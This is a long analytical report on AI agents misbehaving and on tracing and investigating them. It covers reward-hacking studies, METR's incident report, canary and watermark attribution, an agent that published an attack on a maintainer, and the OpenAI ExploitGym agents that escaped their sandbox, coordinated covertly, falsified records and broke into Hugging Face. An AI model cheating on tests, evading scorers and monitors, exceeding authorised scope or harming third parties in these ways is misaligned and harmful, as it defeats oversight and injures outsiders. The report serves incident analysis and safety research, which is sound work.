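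Small changes to an agent's instructions or surroundings can have very large effects:

| What changed | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions replaced loose ones | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| The agent could stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| The prompt added "This session is recorded." | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 tasks | 6 of 60 | Ghosh |
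| The prompt forbade special-casing the tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 tasks | 1 of 60 | Ghosh |

Other agents' work can also strongly affect whether an agent cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test. Working alone, 7 per cent of agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Testing an agent alone could therefore badly mislead its developer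 about how it will behave in a team.

These results fit the definition of brittleness well, but they do not mean that every warning works. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. In one, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's typical result instead of learning to predict it. This raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new users. The researchers' AI judges found cheating in 57.1 per cent of runs. A rule against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. Without that rule, the prompt asked only for the best score, so some of what the judges called cheating may have been a literal reading of the request.

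Prasad and colleagues also found that the same agent would cheat in some runs and not in others, even when the tasks had the same structure. Developers can estimate how often a model will cheat on a certain kind of task, but often can't predict whether it will cheat in a given run. Even the effect of difficulty is hard to predict. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what models can solve. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can find a shortcut. Both findings could be right, since the tasks in *Coding or Cheating?* were hard but solvable, while those Zhong and colleagues used were impossible.

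### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Tests with deliberately faulty tasks don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a broader study, its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR gathered incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and what it did to avoid detection.

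The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents, including agents breaking out of restricted environments, gaining extra permissions, making up results and covering their tracks. The incidents show that such behaviour occurred at several companies, but not how often it occurs, because nobody counted the runs that went well. The total also depends on how hard each company looked for incidents.

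METR did calculate a cheating rate for its own long tasks, which the newsletter secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, puts at 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks. This figure leaves out failed attempts to cheat because it counts only runs that seemed to succeed. Attempts could be much more common. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. One agent that was supposed to speed up a program disabled the timer instead. Another, which had to recreate a program from scratch, secretly ran the original to get the answers.

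METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On this evidence, developers so far have more reason to expect an agent to fake success than to seize power for its own sake, which some arguments about goals shared by many agents might suggest it would do.

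### Agents that find another route

One objection to calling these agents brittle is that they are good at getting around obstacles. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, agents could no longer succeed by editing them, but some still passed by special-casing the tests or redefining comparisons. In one of METR's incidents, as 80,000 Hours describes it, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use another AI model through an account that had run out of credit. It searched online for someone offering a free model and used that instead, although the instructions had named a particular one. Zhang describes similar persistence in the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which kept looking for other ways to do their tasks after the ordinary ones had failed.

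The objection is right about how capable agents pursue a goal once they have started, but a small change can still affect whether they start cheating. One short sentence telling Sonnet that the session was recorded prevented most of its cheating, though it still cheated on six of the 60 tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wide range of methods on the conflicting repair tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 mostly edited the tests, so read-only files worked particularly well against it. With the more flexible models, a designer can predict more confidently that some runs will end in a false pass than how the agent will get there, so blocking the one method found in testing is a weak safeguard.

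By 2026, developers of language-model agents could have foreseen that an agent might cheat when it could not meet its target honestly. From their own tests, they could have estimated roughly how often an agent would cheat on particular kinds of task, but not in which run or, in many cases, by what method. An operator knows less about the model but controls much of its situation. The operator can set a target that the agent has some chance of meeting, state which methods are forbidden, and give the agent a way to report failure.

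Suppose the subscription company had told its retention agent to keep 95 per cent of customers when most of those who wrote in had already decided to leave. That would resemble an impossible task, and the company would have had good reason to expect trouble. But nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and data tasks in which a computer checks the result, so the company would have had better reason to expect false retention figures than threats.

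## Tracing an unknown agent to the account that runs it

The customer who received the retention agent's threat can't tell whose agent sent it, and the vendor, which has the account on record, doesn't know that anyone was harmed. Even if she complains, the vendor can't quickly use a report of a threatening email to find the session that sent it among all those running at the time. Chocron and colleagues point out that in the Hugging Face break-in, it became clear whose agent was responsible only when Hugging Face's investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI.

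Investigators can often trace an agent by ordinary means, combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for a single incident, and that human attackers are just as hard to trace. They are concerned about volume, because every case needs several organisations to cooperate and agents can cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

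### The canary protocol

Because the vendor logs whatever text reaches its model, an investigator who can get the agent to read a distinctive signal, called a canary, can ask the vendor which account received it. Chocron and colleagues give this job to an "authority", such as the police or a platform's abuse team, because a vendor should not search its customers' sessions for anyone who asks. In the retention case, the protocol would run as follows:

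1. The authority works out what the agent reads, which here is customers' email, and draws up a list of signals that would look natural there. It picks k of them at random and keeps the choice secret.
2. It writes those k signals into something the agent will read. With the customer's permission, it might answer the threat in her name.
3. It notes when the agent read the message and sets a window around that time, wide enough to allow for queues and for clocks that disagree.
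4. It sends the k signals, the window and a threshold m to every vendor taking part. Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in the window and lists those containing at least m of the signals.
5. The vendor reviews the listed sessions, starting with the closest matches. It can then warn or suspend the account, or give the authority the details under legal process.

The operator does not have to cooperate or register anything in advance, and the vendor keeps unrelated sessions to itself.

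The agent has to read the planted content, which is easy to arrange if it answers email. If it only contacts people on its own initiative, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant the signals there, with an alert that records when the agent reads them. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else. If the agent has stopped for good, it is too late to plant anything, but the vendor could still search its logs for a long and unusual passage that the agent must have read, such as the customer's original email, provided the logs go back far enough.

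### Exact strings and signals carried by meaning

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to the agent. One string is enough, so k and m are both 1 and the vendor only has to run a text search. In the tests, the search found every code planted in a conversation. However, the operator's software may change a string before the model receives it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Speech recognition can mistranscribe a code, a browsing tool may strip out part of a page, and an agent running short of space may replace old messages with a summary.

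Other canaries depend on meaning, style or structure, such as an angry tone in a phone call or the layout and purpose of a web page. These survive rewording much better, but the vendor needs a trained classifier to recognise them. They are also too common to identify anyone individually, since many customers are angry, so the authority has to rely on an unusual combination. The list for the conversation tests had 30 signals, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five and more than 14 million sets of nine.

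An operator who tries to evade detection can lower the vendor's chance of finding the agent, but this generally makes the agent worse at its task.

### What the tests found

For the conversation tests, Chocron and colleagues had a language model write 200,000 twelve-turn conversations about everyday requests for help. For each signal, they then had a model rewrite one of the human side's messages, keeping its topic and meaning. For the web tests, they planted signals in real pages from a public archive. In the hacking tests, an agent attempted fifteen security puzzles, each with a hidden text that it could reach only by exploiting a flaw in a website. The signals were in the website's pages. They also ran the detectors on unmarked material of each kind to measure how often an innocent session would match.

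| Material | Signals planted (k) | Signals required (m) | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | Innocent matches per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages | 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 200 |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Hacking | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
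| Hacking | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

The conversation results are the best supported, since their false-match rates come from about 180,000 unmarked conversations. But a language model wrote all of them, and real customers may be angry or long-winded in different proportions. The hacking rates come from only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more false match would add about 0.7 percentage points. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked, and the extra text may have made the detectors look better than they are.

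### Ten thousand conversations in the window

A false-match rate of 1.5 per cent can still produce a long list of false matches, because a large vendor may have many conversations open at once. Suppose the window contains 10,000 conversations besides the one with the retention agent. If the vendor requires three signals out of five, it should expect about 150 innocent conversations on its list. The right one will also be on the list in 96.4 per cent of searches, but a conversation picked at random from the list would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being the right one.

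Requiring six of the nine signals cuts the innocent matches to about 20. But the right conversation is then missing from the list in 21 per cent of searches, and in those searches everyone under review is innocent. If the authority doesn't know which vendor is involved and has to ask five, each with the same traffic, the innocent matches rise to about 100.

Adding signals also helps less than it would if they occurred independently. If the signals were independent and equally common, a rate of 1.5 per cent for three out of five would mean that each appeared in about 12 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate for six out of nine would then be about 0.02 per cent, but the measured rate was ten times that. Some ordinary conversations probably contain many of the signals at once, as when an angry customer also repeats herself and threatens to leave.

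An authority that can reach the agent again could repeat the exercise the next day with new signals and look for accounts that appear on both lists. Most people who matched by chance the first time would have finished their conversations by then. This works less well against a large operator, such as a company that handles thousands of support conversations through one account, because its account could easily appear on both lists by chance.

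The vendor's quickest check is probably to read the matching conversations. If one of the 20 contains the threat the customer received, the vendor has found the account. However, this means someone reads the private conversations of about 20 strangers. Suspending every account on the list instead would do far more harm to innocent customers than to the agent.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and identifiers

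Several other techniques are supposed to show where an agent or its output came from, but they identify different things:

| Technique | What it can identify | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | The account at the vendor | An agent that is still reading, and a vendor with logs |
| Ordinary watermark | The model that wrote a text | A vendor that marks its output |
| Watermark with a label | An account, if the label encodes one | The same, and a long enough text |
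| Model fingerprint | The model | Known responses or other traits to compare |
| Traffic fingerprint | The agent product | A website that records visits in detail |
| Agent identifier | One running agent, its vendor and perhaps its user | Someone to issue identifiers and services that check them |

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a vendor builds into a model's choice of words, which a detector can find but a reader won't notice. An ordinary watermark is only present or absent, so it can at best prove which model produced a text. Chocron and colleagues argue that this limit applies to watermarks in general, but newer designs also carry a label. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested labels of up to 64 bits in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* and suggest using them for user IDs or timestamps. If the retention agent's vendor had labelled its text this way, the threat itself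 might have contained the account number, and nobody would have had to contact the agent again.

*HiMark* (2026), another such design, hides 32 bits in a text of 300 tokens, enough to number more than four billion accounts. Its extraction accuracy after paraphrasing was 90.01 per cent. How useful that is for tracing depends largely on whether the figure counts whole labels or single bits. If it counts single bits and errors are independent, all 32 will be right only about 3 per cent of the time, and a wrong bit can point to somebody else's account. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that the usual measures give users little practical information, and propose a confidence score for each bit. A two-sentence threat is also much shorter than 300 tokens, and the vendor would have to label everything its customers generate in case one of them later does harm.

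Model fingerprints identify a model from its responses or internal traits, but even a perfect fingerprint can't distinguish between the thousands of operators who use the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents built on the same release would have the same weight hash, a short code computed from the numbers that training produced.

Websites can also study how a visitor behaves. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel, and recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection and every mouse movement. Their classifier told six agent products apart, and distinguished them from people and ordinary web crawlers, with 100 per cent accuracy. Claude and Gemini sent almost identical traffic but handled the mouse and keyboard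 differently. The researchers used their own site and tasks they had designed, so accuracy may well be lower elsewhere. An investigator who recognised ChatGPT or Claude would at least know which vendor to ask. Three of the six products were open-source frameworks, which an operator may be able to connect to models from various vendors, so recognising one of those would not identify the vendor.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a unique ID for each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would come with information such as who deployed the instance and which other agents it came from. For example, an agent might create several sub-agents, possibly at different vendors, to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and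 then, with a warrant, to its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might get the same result from internet addresses, but more slowly.

Identifiers can also implicate the wrong person. Someone could attach another user's ID to an agent that sends spam or attacks computers, and the innocent user might lack the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues say that digital signatures could make IDs hard to forge, but that an ID should still not be the only evidence in an investigation.

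An ID may also lead only to a pseudonym. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could hold the link and disclose it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. However, any such register reduces anonymity and might discourage whistleblowers.

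Few agents identify themselves reliably yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only 7 of 30 agents publish a stable name and range of internet addresses that websites can check, while 6 use names that imitate the ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, and its signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify the user. Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a program that declares itself to be an AI loses access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that would serve it under a browser's name. Signed requests, which the study recommends, would let small operators prove who they are, but sites could still block their agents.

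*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The project would examine ways to trace an agent's actions to the person or organisation that gave it permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

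### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to the code through the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains that Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors. Willison (2026) recorded on 12 February that the agent had responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

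The 1,100-word post and the account that published it were public, but neither identified a person. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, used the account's public activity to find out how it worked. The account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, since a person would have needed to sleep, but it does not show whether somebody had told the software to attack him.

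Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone claiming to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

The operator came forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh's follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several vendors, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the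 work. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

The operator also published the agent's standing instructions, a file called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, support free speech and not stand down when it was right. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" barred the agent from being "an asshole" or leaking private information and declared everything else "fair game". Nothing in the file called for an attack on anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable it was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's training.

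The file also allowed the agent to rewrite it. The lines about free speech and not standing down are two of the instructions that seem to best explain what the agent did. The operator did not know when those lines had appeared or whether the agent had changed them, and so could not say who had written them.

Shambaugh, the target of the post, estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand. He thinks the agent probably acted alone because the research and writing were too fast for a person and included obvious invented facts. But the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, has never given a name, and could have made up the whole story, including the file. The operator's statement appeared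 on the agent's blog, which suggests that its author controlled the agent's accounts. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them.

The canary protocol would have suited this case. The agent read comments on GitHub, so GitHub could have planted a signal in one and asked the vendors to search for it. Because the agent used models from several vendors, a match would have led to an account at the vendor that processed the comment, whose logs would have held only part of the agent's history. But the operator's messages also passed through the agent's models. If the logs from the hours before the attack survived, they might have shown whether the operator had asked for the attack, which the anonymous statement cannot prove.

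### Agents without a vendor or an evident owner

If MJ Rathbun had run on a downloadable model on the operator's own computer, no vendor could have searched for a canary. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their protocol, arguing that most capable agents, including those criminals use, rely on hosted models because these are better and easier to use. This is a reasonable starting point, but the argument weakens as downloadable models improve, and operators who expect to be traced have the strongest reason to accept a less capable model.

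Identifiers have a similar gap, because people who run their own agents have no vendor to attach an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) suggests that a telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID, and that an automated service could issue IDs to these operators. It leaves the practical details to later work. A law-abiding operator might well sign up, but an agent that can use a stolen telephone account or pass for a human caller could avoid the scheme.

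Investigators are then left with evidence about the machine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that an internet address may change or be shared by many users. If the agent is running on a computer it has broken into, the address leads to another of its victims. The person who launched the agent may also have lost control of it or forgotten that it exists. Finding that person is then a separate task from finding someone who can stop the agent, and whoever the law holds liable may be unable to stop the copies still running.

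### Blaming the wrong state

Mistakes about an agent's owner are most dangerous when the suspect is a government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a crisis exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials, acted as the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody could tell them who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives that had spread around the world.

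In the first round, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. For an attack by terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. Against a rogue agent, they thought it essential to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation. Acting on the wrong suspicion could therefore have alienated the partner it most needed, or started a war over an attack that no government had ordered.

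The exercise does not show how likely such a crisis is, or what real officials would do in one. Its designers withheld the attacker's identity on purpose, so it isn't surprising that the players wanted better ways to attribute the attack. The more useful finding is that the players' options were incompatible, so a government could not simply prepare for every suspect at once. But some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The players also wanted a channel, set up in advance, for talking to China about rogue agents.

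A state might exploit the same uncertainty. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an AI agent played the attacker in a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS concluded that Beijing could use selective disruption and altered data to slow an American mobilisation "while preserving ambiguity". If governments came to accept rogue agents as a common cause of attacks, a state could blame one for its own operation.

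Tracing such an attack to an account with a vendor would narrow the possibilities but not establish who was responsible or whether they intended it. The vendor's nationality is weak evidence of the operator's. Chocron and colleagues cite an espionage campaign against about thirty targets in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a product of the American company Anthropic. Even if the account belonged to a government laboratory, its staff might have ordered the attack or lost control of a test. This is why RAND's players wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

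## Reconstructing an incident from its records: the Hugging Face intrusion

Once investigators know whose agent did the harm, they still have to work out what it did and why. Both answers depend on records that someone kept before anyone knew they would be needed. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and ask what evidence would show which of these contributed to an incident.

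Cognitive errors can occur at any step of a task. A coding agent adding payments to a website, for example, might overlook code that already does part of the job, or misunderstand subscriptions and charge customers only once. It might also build its own form for card details when the payment company offers a safer one, or make the right choices but leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" for flaws in visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

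### Which records answer which questions

| Record | Causes it can help to identify |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning traces, replies and actions, with times | All three kinds |
| The system prompt and the logs of the scaffolding | System factors |
| Users' requests, and the web pages, emails and other text the model read | Contextual factors |
| Training details, and a log of changes to the model and its software | System factors |
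| Each tool's version, permissions, errors and state | Contextual factors |
| The exact model and its settings | All three kinds, mostly by rerunning the incident |

A reasoning trace can sometimes help distinguish between two explanations that fit the same outward behaviour. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public advisories about the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the software had let a malicious email through, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The trace might settle that, though what a model writes before it acts does not always match the process that produced the action. Public incident databases rarely contain traces, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports.

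Logs also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it found a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A customer who waited six weeks to complain about the retention agent's threat might therefore find that the vendor had no copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a fixed period, with a longer one for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, and extending it when an incident needs investigation.

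### Finding the fault among several agents

When several agents work together, investigators also need to know which agent's mistake led to the harm. Suppose the subscription company uses one agent to read customers' records, a second to write emails and a third to send them. The first wrongly notes that a customer owes money, the second writes a threat about the debt, and the third sends it. All three contributed, but correcting the first agent's note alone might have prevented the threat.

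The Who&When dataset, published in 2025, tests whether language models can find such a point in a log. It contains records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the exact step in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than guessing. Newer models may well do better, but finding the step will usually remain harder than finding the agent because a log contains many more steps than agents.

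### Two inquiries into one break-in

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack on its systems before OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes using a language model to separate real security signals from routine noise. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. The company then had AI agents go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. By then it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model was involved or who was running it.

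In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. It recovered them from logs the agents had left in a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the few that worked gave the agents access.

OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks. According to its technical report, on 12 May an agent in training that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Artifactory is a store of software packages from which agents could install programs without going on the internet. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and an internal team noticed some of this activity.

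On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw the agents using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) features this decision prominently. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access, fixed the flaw they had used and switched to an empty copy of Artifactory. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

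When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems, which it linked to ExploitGym. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them.

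The matching credentials meant that both companies might be investigating the same incident. The connection became much stronger because Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The connection depended on OpenAI detecting a later intrusion into its own systems and finding the credentials. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, linking the two investigations might have taken much longer.

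### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on site over three visits. They had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

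On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them a less complete set of about 280 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They could identify the agent for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

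For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time AI analysts traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that had posted them, and six more to an agent but not to an action. They did far better than the methods tested on Who&When, but they had an easier question, since finding out who posted a message doesn't establish whether the attack would have happened without it.

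The fuller set changed the findings by letting the investigators follow projects from one agent to another. Until then, they had not known that agents had falsified some of the records. Anyone who receives a selection of transcripts from a developer should run a similar check, using a list of events that the developer did not use to make the selection.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off for the test.

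### What the agents were told to do, and what they did

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a flag, a piece of hidden data that proves the break-in worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that the agent could use only the specified flaw and that any other method would fail.

| What the task or its set-up allowed | What agents did |
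|---|---|
| Attacking one target program | Attacked Hugging Face |
| Using only the specified flaw | Worked out how the test generated its flags, so that they could calculate them |
| Working alone | Exchanged messages and divided up the work |
| Installing packages from an internal store | Used the store to communicate and reach the internet |

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent decided that its task was impossible and asked others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed parts of their work on again. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the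 test, because the results might help the others.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

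The instructions were clear to the agents. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found many such remarks, though their searches for these covered only samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person but did not.

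Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it regarded the activity as malicious. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to, although it continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into giving access. These agents could evidently recognise a limit, and in a few cases it affected what they did.

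The agents may also have treated one another's requests as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. If an agent took an assignment on the board for a legitimate order, its stated goal would include more than the task OpenAI had written. This might explain why so many agents joined the attack, but it hardly excuses those that had written that the attack was out of scope.

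### A scoring check that OpenAI had not used

Within hours of starting the board, the agents could calculate the flag for any of their tasks and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. An agent that had seen its calculated flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find that moment in its transcript.

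As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had used no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, such as replacing the target program with an easier one, altering their records or interfering with the scoring itself. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Someone who knew the real scoring rule, but not what the agents believed about it, would have expected them to submit their flags and stop.

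To identify motives, the investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, in shared access or credentials in 66, and in helping other agents in 21. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent.

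OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. This fits some of the transcripts, but an interest in the scorer is more consistent with the fact that the agents could already calculate their flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully and the two main motives often overlapped. For example, an agent might want records of other attempts because they contained a solution or because they showed how the scorer had treated one. Some agents had no clear plan and just hoped to find something useful.

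### Causes in the task and in the training

The most obvious contextual factor is that many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. The creators did not intend this; it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw will allow a break-in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. This is lower than the estimated share of impossible tasks, although every impossible task should be unsolved. OpenAI's count of solved tasks may include some in which an agent got the flag by another route.

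Whichever figure is closer, difficulty clearly mattered. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the 198 unsolved ones. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to work were more likely to use the board. But impossibility alone can't explain the scale of the attack. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some for days, and they shared a package store that let them see one another's activity.

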